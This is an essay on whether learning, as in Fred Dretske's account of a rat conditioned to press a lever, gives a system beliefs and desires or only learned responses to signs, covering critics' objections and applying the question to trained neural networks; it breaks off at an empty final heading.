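# Does learning give a system beliefs and desires, or only learned responses to signs?

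## How Dretske gets a belief and a desire from a rat learning to press a lever

Beliefs and desires are the states people cite to explain what someone does. A man walks into the kitchen because he wants a beer and thinks there is one in the fridge. His belief represents the world as being a certain way and may be false, while his desire is for an outcome that may never come about. Philosophers of mind disagree about what it takes for an animal or a machine to have such states. The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave an influential answer, chiefly in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He argued that learning can make beliefs and desires out of parts that are not themselves mental: a brain state that goes along with some feature of the surroundings, a bodily movement, and a reward. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (2009), Dretske defended the title's slogan but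 admitted that he could not specify the sense in which he meant it. Critics reply that the learning he describes gives an animal only a learned response to a sign. The debate began with rats and birds and now includes artificial neural networks, which acquire most of their abilities by training.

Dretske's standard case is a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever and a food dispenser in which psychologists study learning by reward. Lockery and Stich (1989) describe the case in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*. The cage has a light, and pressing the lever brings food only while the light is on. An untrained rat can see the light, so some state of its brain, C, occurs when the light goes on. At first C has no effect on the rat's paws. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. As this happens again and again, C gradually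 comes to cause the pressing movement, M, a process psychologists call operant conditioning. Dretske's theory of belief is an account of this change, and in particular of the role that C's relation to the light played in it.

### Indication, function and recruitment

C carries information about the light, and Dretske's name for this relation is indication. Write F for the light's being on. In the definition that Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives, C indicates F just in case the probability of F, given C and certain fixed background conditions, is one. For the rat, the background conditions might include working eyes and the absence of any other lamp. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, had already defined the information in a signal in nearly the same way, with a second clause added:

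P(F | C, k) = 1, but P(F | k) < 1

Here k is what the receiver already knows, and the second clause requires that this knowledge alone leave F uncertain. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left only if this is certain given the reading.

Dretske had reasons for setting a standard as strict as certainty. Suppose a probability of .9 were enough. A signal could then make it .91 probable that the light is on and .91 probable that the food tray is full. It would carry each piece of information but might not carry the information that both are true, because the probability of both may fall below .9 (it is about .83 if the two are independent). Chains of signals could fail in the same way. If the sound in the hall carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound ought to carry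 the information that someone is pressing the button. Dretske calls this the xerox principle, and it can fail if the probability at each link is only .91. He also thought that a lower threshold would separate information from knowledge, since someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not thereby know that it is red.

One worry is that few signals in nature meet the standard. Lockery and Stich require only a strong correlation. A rat would presumably still learn to press if its brain state accompanied the light nineteen times in twenty. The weaker standard therefore seems enough to explain learning, even if a theory of knowledge needs the stricter one.

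Most indication has nothing to do with minds. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, and if the tree stood in dry country, the ring may also indicate that a lot of rain fell that year. C likewise indicates not only that the light is on but also that current is flowing through the bulb and, in this cage, that pressing the lever will bring food. Because C indicates several things at once, doubts arise about how precise a learned content can be.

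Indication also cannot be mistaken. If F does not hold, nothing indicates F, and Dretske says false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Beliefs can be false, so a theory of belief needs more than indication. Dretske adds the notion of a function. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature changes, and an engineer wired it to the furnace for that reason, so its function is to indicate the temperature. If the strip corrodes and sticks, it still has this function but fails to perform it, and the thermostat misrepresents the temperature of the room.

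No engineer wired the rat. Dretske's claim is that conditioning can do what the engineer did, and he calls the process recruitment: learning gives an indicator control of a movement because of what it indicates. That yields his definition of representation, which Ludwig states as follows:

C represents F if and only if C was recruited to cause some bodily movement because it indicated F.

The second "because" matters most, since food depended on the light as well as on the press. Other states of the rat's brain indicated other things, perhaps a noise or a smell in the cage, but none of them gained control of the paw because food did not depend on those things. If food had followed every press, whether the light was on or off, C would not have gained its special control either. Any explanation of how C came to cause M must therefore include the fact that C indicated the light. From then on,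 according to Dretske, C has a meaning and can be false. If a flash of sunlight later produces C while the lamp is off, the trained rat presses but gets no food, and C has misrepresented the lamp.

Dretske takes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey the idea that a belief is a map by which we steer. The trained rat steers by C, so C counts as a belief or, as Lockery and Stich also call it, a proto-belief. "Proto-belief" is the more cautious term, and the better one for a learned indicator that steers behaviour, because it leaves open whether the indicator is as precise as a full belief or plays the same role in reasoning.

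Lockery and Stich checked the sketch against the neuroscience of 1989 to see whether real brains contain anything like C and M, and found that it held up rather well. Physiologists had long known of brain states that vary with stimuli, most famously from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual system. They had also known since Charles Sherrington that stimulating the right region of the brain or spinal cord can produce a twitch, a scratch or a blink. How operant conditioning connects those brain states to the regions that produce movement was mostly unknown. More was known about classical conditioning, in which a reward follows a stimulus whatever the animal does (Pavlov's dog got meat powder after the bell without having to earn it), so Lockery and Stich drew mainly on that. Their disagreement with Dretske is about whether the sketch, which may be sound for animals, is any guide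 to human thought.

### What the content of C explains

Dretske wanted the rat example to explain how a state with content can cause anything, as well as to supply a definition. As Jaegwon Kim explains in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010), Dretske owes this account because he accepts the view, often associated with Donald Davidson, that reasons justify an action by being its cause. But a complete neurological account of the lever press would run from the light on the retina, through the brain, to the muscles of the paw, without mentioning what any state means. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Dretske's example of a soprano whose high notes can shatter a glass, although the meaning of the words she sings has nothing to do with it. Beliefs might likewise move bodies by their physical properties alone.

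His answer relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause, which he was still using in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004). Moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and program that make the mouse move the cursor are the structuring causes. The light is the triggering cause of the rat's press, since it sets off C, which sets off M. A structuring cause explains why C produces M in this rat, when it did nothing of the kind before training and might have come to produce a turn of the head instead. That explanation mentions what C indicated. Dretske holds that people who ask for an agent's reasons are asking for a structuring cause, because he takes behaviour to be the process of an inner state causing a movement. If an experimenter lifts the rat's paw and puts it on the lever, the paw moves but the rat has done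 nothing. Explaining behaviour therefore means explaining why C causes M. On this view, neurology can fully explain how the light led to the movement, while content still helps explain why the rat's brain is wired so that it does.

Ludwig objects that C acquires the function of indicating the light only after it has come to cause M, so that function cannot explain why C came to cause M. The explanation is the earlier fact that C indicated the light during training. A defender can say that citing C's content is a way of citing such earlier facts, but Ludwig replies that one might as well cite them directly and leave content out. He seems right that C becomes a representation, in the strict sense, too late to explain how it became connected to M. The objection is less damaging to the claim that C is a belief of some kind, since it grants that C came to control the paw because of how C was related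 to the light.

### Where the desire comes from

Food that follows a press can build a link between C and M, provided the rat is hungry. A click from the dispenser might also follow every press, but clicks alone do not usually teach rats anything. Dretske calls the condition of the rat that makes food effective a pure desire. As Ludwig states it, the pure desire for a reward R is the tendency for a link to form between an indicator and a movement M when performing M while the indicator occurs results in R. The rat wants whatever reinforces its behaviour while it is in this condition. The definition does not require the rat to represent food or think about what pressing will lead to, and critics have asked whether such a bare receptivity counts as wanting something.

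Belief and desire explain different things about the lever press. C took control, rather than another state in the rat's brain, because it indicated the light, and so the rat presses when the light is on. C came to control pressing because the rat had a desire for food. The rat could equally have scratched or sniffed, but those movements brought no food. If C had not indicated the light during training, or the rat had not desired food, C would not have become linked to pressing.

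The desire still matters after training. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* collects passages from *Explaining Behavior* in which the belief's function is to indicate the conditions that will lead to M if the right motivational state is also present. A trained rat that sees the bar does not press it unless it is hungry. The thermostat is again roughly similar, since its strip registers the temperature all day but the furnace comes on only when the reading is below the dial setting. Each press therefore needs both a state about the surroundings and a state of wanting, which is a good part of what people mean when they explain why someone walked to the kitchen.

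Dretske extended the scheme to people with little change. A duke stands up because the queen has entered the room. Her entry causes in him a state that represents it, and that state makes him stand, much as the strip switches on the furnace. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that the two cases share little more than the English word "because". A Dutch speaker can use "doordat" for the furnace and "aangezien" for the duke but can't swap them, which suggests that the first sentence gives a cause and the second a reason. This is weak evidence, because by the essay's own account a third Dutch word, "omdat", fits both sentences, and a language could have separate words for reasons and for other causes even if every reason were a cause. The essay's suggestion that the duke has something the thermostat lacks is harder to dismiss, but it can't be tested without specifying what he has.

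### What common sense expects of beliefs and desires

We ordinarily expect a lot of anything we say has beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes desire by its usual effects on how a person acts, feels and thinks. If Nora desires tea, she will typically make herself a cup, and if she can't have it at once, she will feel the urge to make some. Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, starts from a triangle of belief, desire and behaviour, in which anything that can think does what it expects will get it what it wants. A creature that fits the triangle has a belief-desire psychology, meaning that it has distinct states about how things are and about what it wants, and the two jointly determine what it does.

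Dretske's critics complain that his rat falls short of this, and they complain of different things. Their demands come to four requirements.

1. A belief has precise content that can be false. A woman can believe that the man at the door is her cousin without believing that he is Susan's husband, even if her cousin is Susan's husband. If the man turns out to be a stranger, she was wrong.

2. A belief has different effects in different company, that is, alongside different beliefs and desires. Ludwig's example is the belief that someone has insulted you. If you are timid you may do nothing. If you are quick to anger you may return the insult or hit the person, and a more patient temper may set you to planning a public embarrassment.

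3. Beliefs lead by inference to new states. A man finds the baker's shutters down on a weekday, remembers that the baker closes on weekdays only for public holidays, and concludes that the bank will be shut as well. Nobody has told him about the bank and he has not been near it.

4. A goal can change separately from belief. Nora knows that the tea is in the left-hand cupboard. If her doctor tells her to give up tea and she takes the advice, she stops going to the cupboard that same day. She still knows where the tea is.

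The four requirements only organize the objections, and Dretske need not accept them all. He could say that they describe the beliefs of adult humans, who have language and many other beliefs, and that a simpler animal can have simpler ones. Lockery and Stich, although they are critics, give this reply some support. They think that most theorists have modelled all mental representation on conscious human thought, when there may be several quite different kinds, each useful for explaining some sort of behaviour. On that view, a rat that meets one requirement but fails another may still have one of these other kinds of representation.

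The requirements are still useful because they separate a belief-desire psychology from something much simpler that could look the same in the cage. The simpler thing is an indicator-response mapping, a learned link from an internal indicator to an output, with no separate state for the goal and no reasoning in between. The only trace of past food in such a rat would be the strength of the link between C and M. The rat would press when the light came on, and an observer who saw only this could not tell whether it pressed in order to get food. Dretske's rat may not be so simple, since it presses only when hungry, but that alone does not settle the matter, because hunger could switch a response on and off without the rat having any idea what the response is for.

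### Why learning, and not evolution or design

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reduces Dretske's theory of action to three conditions. An internal state of the system correlates with a feature of the environment, the system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. A bird that finds red pellets tasty and learns to peck at them selectively meets all three. Daniel Dennett asked in 1991 why the second condition has to require learning. Evolution or an engineer can also link an inner indicator to a movement, and in both cases the link exists because of what the indicator indicates. A bird that hatched with a taste for red pellets and the same wiring would peck at them in the same way.

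The direct reply is that without the learning condition, far too many things would qualify. Thermostats would act on their beliefs. So would the scarlet gilia, Dretske's example of a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must correlate with the season and cause the change, but hardly anyone would say that thought governs the colour of the flowers. Butlin reasonably calls this reply simple but unsatisfying. It shows that the condition excludes plants and thermostats, as we want, but doesn't explain what learning contributes.

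Dretske's appeal to learning can be defended further. As Lockery and Stich point out, a person wired the thermostat, and that person's own beliefs and goals remain unexplained, so a designed link doesn't help explain where beliefs come from in the first place. The gilia has no designer, but its link was there from the start, and nothing its inner state indicated during the plant's own life put the link there. In the trained rat, the indicator gained control of the paw through its relation to this light in this cage. If the experimenter had tied the food to a tone, the same rat would have been wired differently. Butlin suggests a related defence, taken from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook of artificial intelligence, that an agent should be autonomous, meaning somewhat independent of its designers' knowledge or, more generally, of the information that went into its initial form.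 Butlin thinks a full justification would need more, but grants Dretske the point for the sake of argument.

The condition also creates a problem in the case of people. Ludwig imagines someone, perhaps yourself, who has existed for only five minutes. We would still explain what this person does by citing reasons, but on Dretske's theory we could not, because the person's inner states have no learning history. Ludwig thinks that this alone would justify rejecting the claim that reasons are structuring causes, but he prefers to rest his case on other arguments. That seems wise, because every actual rat and person has a past, and intuitions about people without one are hard to weigh against a theory of ordinary people. The example does show how much Dretske's verdict depends on where a state came from. The four requirements mostly concern what the state can do now, so the two tests could give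 different results for the same creature.

### The same question for a neural network

Animals are no longer the only things that learn. An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number called its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight that expresses the strength of the connection, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. The network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and produces other numbers, such as a probability for each possible label.

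An untrained network gives useless answers because its weights typically start at random values. In supervised learning, the training procedure gives the network an example, compares the output with the correct answer, calculates which small change to each weight would have brought the output closer, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this with further examples, often for millions of rounds. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an action and receives a numerical reward instead of a correct answer, and the procedure adjusts the weights so that actions that lead to more reward become more likely.

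Programmers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but they usually don't decide what the patterns of activation in its middle layers will stand for. These patterns form during training, and some come to correlate with things in the world. Butlin gives the example of a pattern that occurs when the input is a picture of a panda and that raises the probability of the label "panda". Training tends to preserve the weights that give the pattern this effect, so the pattern causes the label because it correlates with pictures of pandas. If the pattern is C and the label is M, the case looks very much like the rat's. By Dretske's conditions, the network seems to have learned to think that there is a panda in the picture. A critic will say that it has only an indicator-response mapping. It is less clear what corresponds to the rat's desire. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal is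 a natural candidate, but a network that learns from correct answers has nothing much like the rat's food.

Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because he thought real intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be. This is surprising, as Butlin says, because Dretske had already mentioned learning in connectionist systems, the neural networks of the 1980s, in *Explaining Behavior*. People build the network and write the training procedure, but the weights that make it sort pandas from other animals come from its training, just as the link between C and M came from the rat's time in the cage.

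## What a bird that avoids butterflies believes

Nothing else in the rat's cage looked like the light, but a bird that hunts butterflies encounters different species that look alike. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they feed on, and a bird that eats a few soon learns to avoid them. The viceroy looks like the monarch but, in the version of the story that philosophers use, tastes fine. Birds that have learned to avoid monarchs avoid viceroys too. Dretske used this example himself, and his critics used it to argue against him.

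In his terms, the bird has an inner state C that occurs when it sees a monarch, and because of learning, C now makes the bird turn away. C is therefore a proto-belief. If the bird also turns away from a viceroy, whether it has made a mistake depends on what C represents.

### Three classes of butterfly

Lockery and Stich suppose that the bird has eaten several foul-tasting monarchs, a viceroy or two with no ill effects, and one monarch that for some reason had stored none of the substance. C correlates with three overlapping classes of insect, and which of them C is taken to represent determines when C is false.

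| If C represents | Foul-tasting monarch | Harmless monarch | Viceroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a foul-tasting monarch | true | false | false |
| a monarch | true | true | false |
| a monarch or a viceroy | true | true | true |

Dretske's rule is that C represents whatever it was recruited for indicating. Only the foul-tasting monarchs punished the bird, so by this rule C represents foul-tasting monarchs.

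Lockery and Stich think this answer is wrong. Suppose pressing the lever now brings food only some of the times the light flashes. By the same rule, the rat's inner state would represent only the flashes when a press brings food. But surely, they say, the rat has learned about every flash of the light, since otherwise we couldn't explain why it presses on the flashes that bring no food. They add that both kinds of flash trigger the rat's inner state in exactly the same way, so nothing in the rat distinguishes them.

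Nothing in the bird distinguishes monarchs from viceroys either. If C represents whatever sets it off, it represents monarchs, viceroys and anything else that looks enough like them, so it is never false. Dretske therefore seems to have to choose between a content that the animal cannot tell apart from others and a content that cannot be false. A belief was supposed to have content that is precise and can also be false.

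Neither argument against Dretske's rule is decisive. The rat's inner state occurs at every flash and causes pressing, which is enough to explain why the rat presses at every flash, whatever the state represents. A rat that wrongly took every flash to be a rewarded one would press just as often. As for telling things apart, Lockery and Stich themselves point out that a man can believe the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without knowing how to distinguish diamonds from fakes. He presumably has other beliefs about diamonds, though, and could ask a jeweller. The bird has nothing like that, so its history alone has to make C a state about foul-tasting monarchs.

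A defender of Dretske can say that the bird's history rules out "a monarch or a viceroy" as the content of C. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, imagines someone with an inner state that occurs at the sight of cows and sometimes, by mistake, at the sight of horses. The state carries only the information that a cow or a horse is present. But suppose the state leads the person to fetch a milking stool, and in the past this worked out well because a cow was there. Cows gave the state its control over stool-fetching, so it represents cows. Similarly, viceroys did nothing to connect C with turning away, and each harmless meal probably weakened the connection. That is a good reason to reject "a monarch or a viceroy" as the content, and if we do, the bird that turns away from a viceroy has made a mistake on either of the other two readings.

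### Where the viceroys thin out

Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, raised a difficulty about indication. On Dretske's definition, C indicates a monarch only if C would not have occurred without one. That condition holds where there are no viceroys, but where both species are common, C indicates only that a monarch or a viceroy is present. A species of bird might live all across a state, with both butterflies common at one end and viceroys gradually thinning out until there are none at the other. Stich sees no principled way to say where C stops indicating "monarch or viceroy" and starts indicating "monarch". A bird in the middle that turns away from a rare viceroy may therefore have mistaken it for a monarch or correctly recognized it as a monarch-or-viceroy.

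Dretske replied in the same journal that year. As Richardson (1996) reports in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, Dretske insisted that indication requires perfect reliability, so C indicates monarchs only at the viceroy-free end of the state. He conceded that he had no principled way to draw the line, but said that this sort of problem arises in many areas of philosophy and that nobody else had solved it. Richardson objects that a strong wind might carry a viceroy to that end of the state, so reliability there is not perfect, and that if we ignore negligible risks, we have to say how small a risk must be to count as negligible.

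Dretske is right that clear cases stay clear even when the boundary is blurred. A stranger consequence is that two birds with the same brains and the same past meals could differ in what C indicates because of butterflies neither has met. Rupert's version avoids this for what C represents, which depends on the butterflies from which the bird learned to turn away, not on every butterfly it might meet.

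Stich's other examples concern how far along a chain of causes a state's content lies. In his version of the rat's cage, the experimenter closes one switch that turns on the light and a second that connects the bar to the food dispenser. The rat's inner state then indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, that the city's power grid is working, and that pressing the bar will produce food or, more exactly, a piece of Rat Chow. Stich is happy to rule out the power grid, but he has no idea how the notion of a function could be used to choose among several of the others.

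The same trouble arises outside the laboratory. Fido's owner, Clyde, is usually kind but sometimes comes home drunk and beats him. When Clyde is drunk he fumbles with the lock, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. The state that sends Fido to the basement indicates a certain sound, but it also indicates that Clyde is drunk, that Clyde is in a nasty mood, and that Fido will get a beating unless he hides.

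Dretske discussed a case of this kind in an earlier paper, "Misrepresentation", which Richardson summarizes. Some bacteria in northern waters contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, which takes them down and away from the oxygen near the surface that would kill them. A bar magnet held nearby can make them swim up into the oxygen and die. It is hard to say whether such a bacterium has misrepresented the oxygen or correctly represented the magnetic field. But suppose that it could also detect bright light, another sign of surface water, and that either sign produced the same inner state. Neither sign would then be necessary for that state, which Dretske takes as a reason to say that the state represents the oxygen-rich water. One could still insist that it represents "magnetism or light". Dretske answers that an animal capable of learning can keep adding signs to the list,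 whereas we expect the content of a representation to stay the same.

This helps with Fido. If he later learns to hide at the smell of whisky or an unsteady step on the path, and the same inner state sends him to the basement each time, we have a reason to think that state is about more than the sound of the lock. We don't have that reason if each sign is linked to hiding separately. Even if the signs share one state, we can't yet tell whether it means "Clyde is drunk" or "Clyde is going to hit me", and the rat's state could still be about food or about Rat Chow.

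### A sea slug's gill

Lockery and Stich's main evidence that nervous systems work as Dretske supposed comes from the sea slug *Aplysia*. When something touches the siphon, a fleshy spout on the slug's body, the slug pulls its gill into a cavity on its back. Sensory neurons from the siphon connect directly to motor neurons that withdraw the gill. A shock to the tail makes the slug withdraw the gill much more strongly. Experimenters paired activity in one siphon sensory neuron with shocks to the tail. Afterwards, activity in that neuron produced a stronger withdrawal than before, but activity in a sensory neuron they had not paired with shocks did not. Later work traced the change to the synapse, the junction between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron.

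The parts correspond to Dretske's. The sensory neuron is C, since its firing indicates a touch on one patch of the siphon, the motor neuron is M, and the shock is the reinforcement. This is classical conditioning, so the shock comes whatever the slug does. Lockery and Stich argue that this difference from the rat does not matter, because in both kinds of conditioning the indicator that gains control is the one that goes along with the relevant stimulus. An electrician wiring up a thermostat starts with no connection, whereas conditioning only strengthened one the slug already had. That difference does not matter either, because Dretske needs only that what the neuron indicates should help explain why this connection grew stronger and another did not.

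The close fit supports recruitment as an account of learning but makes it awkward as an account of belief. If recruitment is enough for belief, then a single sensory neuron, when it fires, is the slug's belief that something is touching that patch of its siphon. Lockery and Stich report that Dretske thought such proto-beliefs were much like his own belief that there was a beer left in the fridge, the only major difference being that people have many more beliefs. In this experiment, the slug also has no counterpart to the rat's desire, because withdrawing the gill produces no reinforcing outcome. It is also unclear whether the neuron represents a touch or danger, since a touch does the slug no harm in itself but makes danger more likely, as Ganson observes in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*.

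Still, Lockery and Stich think Dretske found something useful. Of two hungry birds of the same species, one may avoid viceroys while the other eats them. To explain why they are wired differently, we need to know that the first once ate foul-tasting monarchs, and that its inner state correlated with such monarchs where it lived. Lockery and Stich call explanations like this "quasi-intentional" because they cite both what goes on inside the animal and how that correlates with its surroundings. They leave it to future research whether the study of animal behaviour also needs misrepresentation and belief, and say they would not be disappointed if it didn't.

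### Ramsey's charge that C is only a relay

Lockery and Stich doubt that C has a precise content, and William Ramsey doubts that it represents anything at all. In *The receptor notion and its problems*, a chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) rejects the widespread idea that a state represents whatever it reliably responds to. As Ward (2026) explains in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ramsey thinks that a representation must do a certain job, and that its having a content must be relevant to how the system uses it. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but nobody would say that its role is to represent them. In Ramsey's view, a state that merely responds to one thing and triggers another is a relay switch.

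Dretske's theory requires recruitment as well as a reliable response, but Ramsey argues that recruitment doesn't make something a representation. The firing pin in a gun moves when someone pulls the trigger, and the gunmaker put it there for that reason, yet the pin represents nothing. Similarly, if you plant a tree where its shadow will fall on your porch on sunny afternoons, you are using the shadow's dependence on the sun's position to get shade, not to find out where the sun is. Ramsey would say that the bird's C is likewise only a causal link between a butterfly's wings and a turn of the head.

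Dretske gave part of an answer in *Explaining Behavior*, where he separated learned responses from inherited ones. Some poison dart frogs kill a predator before it can learn to avoid them, so its aversion to their bright colours has to be inborn. If all the poisonous frogs disappeared and only harmless mimics remained, the predator would go on avoiding them. Dretske concluded that information plays no part in producing such behaviour. The firing pin is like the inborn aversion in this respect. A learned response, by contrast, usually fades when the sign no longer predicts anything, which suggests that it depends on the information and not just on the stimulus. However, the bird fits this pattern less well than it seems to, because a bird that avoids everything resembling a monarch will never discover that only viceroys are left.

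In 1991, Dretske responded to Lynne Rudder Baker's charge that his theory was circular. According to Richardson, he proposed that recruitment can happen at two levels. A state first gains control of a movement because of what it indicates, and so acquires a meaning. Learning can then give the state a further role because it has that meaning. For example, a bird that turns away when C occurs might later learn to give a warning call as well. C's meaning would then itself help explain the call. Baker replied that Dretske had already accepted a claim that ruled this out. Richardson agrees with her, but thinks a modified theory can keep the two levels.

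Ganson has a simpler answer to the firing pin example. The wings set off C, but whether turning away does the bird any good depends on how often wings like that go with a foul taste. If there are more viceroys, C will still occur at the same sight and cause the same movement, but the bird will miss more good meals. To explain why turning away has become less successful, we have to mention that C now carries less information about what is bad to eat. Nothing similar is true of the gun, which works as long as the trigger moves the pin and the pin sets off the cartridge. This is the right place to look for a difference, because the information affects how well turning away works even when the chain of causes stays the same.

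Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, adds that Ramsey's conclusion would not follow even if he were right about the tree. The tree shows only that recruitment for a reliable response is not enough to make something a representation, so a state recruited this way could still represent something. Fruit flies, for example, use temperature-sensitive neurons to avoid extreme heat, much as you use the tree, but these neurons may also inform the fly about where the heat is. As Ganson reads him, Ramsey accepts that a receptor's signal can represent something when it figures in learning or inference, which brings him fairly close to Dretske. The dispute continues. Ward, who takes no side, cites several philosophers who think that Ramsey dismissed receptors too quickly.

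Refuting Ramsey would not show that the bird has a belief, though. Ganson's reasoning applies equally to inborn reflexes, and to plants that use the length of the night to flower in the right season. Morgan also finds representations of this modest sort in plants. If they are right, far more things have representations than have beliefs.

### How precise a belief has to be

Imprecise content is a less serious problem than Ramsey's objection would be if it were right. Suppose nobody can say whether C represents a foul-tasting monarch or simply something bad to eat. On either reading, C is false when a viceroy triggers it, and we can explain why the bird passed up a good meal. People's beliefs are often just as imprecise. Someone who refuses a mushroom because they think it is unsafe may have no opinion about its species, and can still be wrong about whether it is safe. Papineau, in *Is Representation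 Rife?*, argues that states simpler than beliefs and desires can have contents, but that the content varies with the biological system we take the state to belong to. This may well be true of the bird's C.

It must be possible for a belief to be false. If C represented whatever set it off, its content would be just a list of the things that make the bird turn away, and there would be little point in calling it even a crude belief. But the bird's training gives us grounds for excluding viceroys from C's content, so C can be false when a viceroy sets it off. The imprecision that Lockery and Stich found therefore counts only against human-like belief. They nearly say this themselves when they allow that the animal model throws light on beliefs of the crudest sort.

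Human beliefs are precise partly because people use them in many ways. Rupert imagines a man who says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom. His inner state could be described as representing "John or Tom", which would fit everything he has said so far. But the same state also leads him to give John something that John had asked to borrow, and a psychologist who takes the state to be about John will predict his behaviour better in new situations. The bird's behaviour provides much less evidence. In the example, C only makes the bird turn away, and it would do that whether it meant "foul-tasting monarch" or "bad to eat".

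## How one belief can lead to many different actions

A bird that turns away whenever C occurs does only one thing with its proto-belief, whereas people can act on a belief in many ways. In Ludwig's insult example, someone who knows only that you believe a colleague has insulted you can't predict whether you will stay silent, answer back or spend a month plotting revenge, and your reaction may differ from one week to the next. Ludwig calls this the plasticity of behaviour and bases an objection to Dretske on it.

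1. A belief has no fixed output. What it causes depends on the person's other beliefs, desires, habits and attitudes, which keep changing, so nobody could write out a complete list of its effects.

2. Recruitment ties an indicator C to one kind of movement, M, and C gets its content in the course of coming to cause M.

3. C's content can therefore help explain, at most, why C causes M. If C later causes a different movement, the content is irrelevant to that, because learning did not recruit C to cause it.

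4. Most of what people do because of a belief is like the different movement in step 3. Dretske's theory therefore leaves out most of the behaviour that beliefs explain.

Ludwig anticipates that a defender of Dretske might say M was never one exact movement, since a rat can press the lever with either paw and there are many ways to tie a shoe. But however broadly we describe silence, a sharp answer and a month of plotting, all they share is that the same belief can cause them. Dretske can't define M as whatever the belief causes, because C's link to M is supposed to explain how C became that belief.

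Dretske's two-level proposal offers a different reply to the third step. It lets a state gain new outputs, as when the bird learns to give a warning call, but only one at a time, each with its own history of reward. If the plotter has never taken revenge before, no reward has connected the belief to plotting. Ludwig's argument is strongest when applied to untrained actions like this one.

### Recruiting a state for a role

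Ludwig himself suggests that Dretske could repair his account by saying that learning recruits the state C for a role in which its effects depend on what other states are present. Citing the belief would then explain why someone is organized so that C leads to plotting when it occurs with patience and a grudge, even if that combination has never come up before.

Ludwig doubts, however, that reinforcement could select such a role. Food that follows a press strengthens only the link between C and pressing. A role would also cover what C causes in situations that never occurred in training, such as when the lever jams, a cat is sitting next to it, or the rat is thirsty instead of hungry. The rat's pure desire for food would have to be a tendency for C to acquire suitable effects in situations that have not yet arisen, and Ludwig is not sure that anyone can make sense of that.

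He also asks how a reward could fit C's role to its content. Which effects suit C depends on what C is about, which is something at a distance, such as a lamp. But the rat's reward system responds only to what reaches the rat, such as the taste of a food pellet, and the pellet tastes the same whatever C indicates.

This second point seems to prove too much. The taste had just as little to do with the lamp in the original training. But pellets arrived only when the lamp was on, so C still came to control the paw because it indicated the lamp. Rewards in enough different situations could shape a role in the same indirect way. Ludwig's first point is harder to answer. A reward for one movement in one situation doesn't determine other movements in other situations, unless the animal can already work out what to do from several states at once. Strengthening single links does not explain where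 that ability comes from.

### Dretske on reasons that interact

Dretske recognised that beliefs must work together, and he called the last chapter of *Explaining Behavior* "The Interactive Nature of Reasons". Andrew Melnyk objected that the theory could not cover novel behaviour. In *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, Dretske (1996) admitted that he had not extended the theory that far, but he rejected the claim that it could not be extended and said that the chapter had been about extending it.

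The idea is that learning gives each state its content separately, and the states can then act together in combinations that are new to the animal. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever when a light is on and, on other days, to climb a ramp when the floor of its cage is wet. One day the light comes on while the floor is wet, and the rat can reach the lever from the ramp. It climbs the ramp and presses the lever. It has never done this before, but we can explain each part of what it did by what one of its inner states indicated during training.

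This reply is fair when a new action consists of old responses, although two indicator-response mappings would produce the same performance. Longer sequences are harder to explain. Hilbert argues in *Content, intention, and explanation* that even if Dretske can account for single pieces of behaviour, he still has to explain why the steps of a long sequence fit together. Sometimes they fit only because the animal's internal structure suits its surroundings, which Hilbert calls chaining. The Australian digger wasp that Carruthers describes in *On Being Simple Minded* seems to be an example. She builds a tower over her burrow and then a bell-shaped structure that keeps out a smaller parasitic wasp. If an experimenter drills a small hole in the neck of the tower, she builds another tower and bell on top of the hole instead of repairing it. Presumably each finished stage triggers the next.

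Other sequences of actions make sense only on the assumption that the agent will reach the goal. A plotter who books a room for next month's meeting gains nothing from it today, and will gain nothing later unless the rest of the plan works. The plotter's earlier responses may never have led to a booking like this one, so it is hard to see which previously learned links Dretske could combine to explain it.

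Dretske could also say that critics expect too much reasoning from animals. In *Minimal rationality* (2006), he held that acting for a reason does not require reasoning well. A man who refuses to fly on the thirteenth because he thinks the date is unlucky is acting for a reason, though a bad one, and that reason explains why he stays at home. Similarly, a rat might press because of what C means without being able to draw any sensible conclusion from it.

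The distinction is a good one and weakens the demand for inference, but it does less to answer Ludwig. The superstitious man would probably fly on the thirteenth if his daughter were in hospital abroad, and on the fourteenth he might tell a nervous friend that it was now safe to travel. Even though he reasons badly, his belief has different effects depending on his other beliefs and desires. The effect of the rat's C depends only on hunger, since C causes pressing if the rat is hungry and nothing if it is not.

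### Information that cannot be used elsewhere

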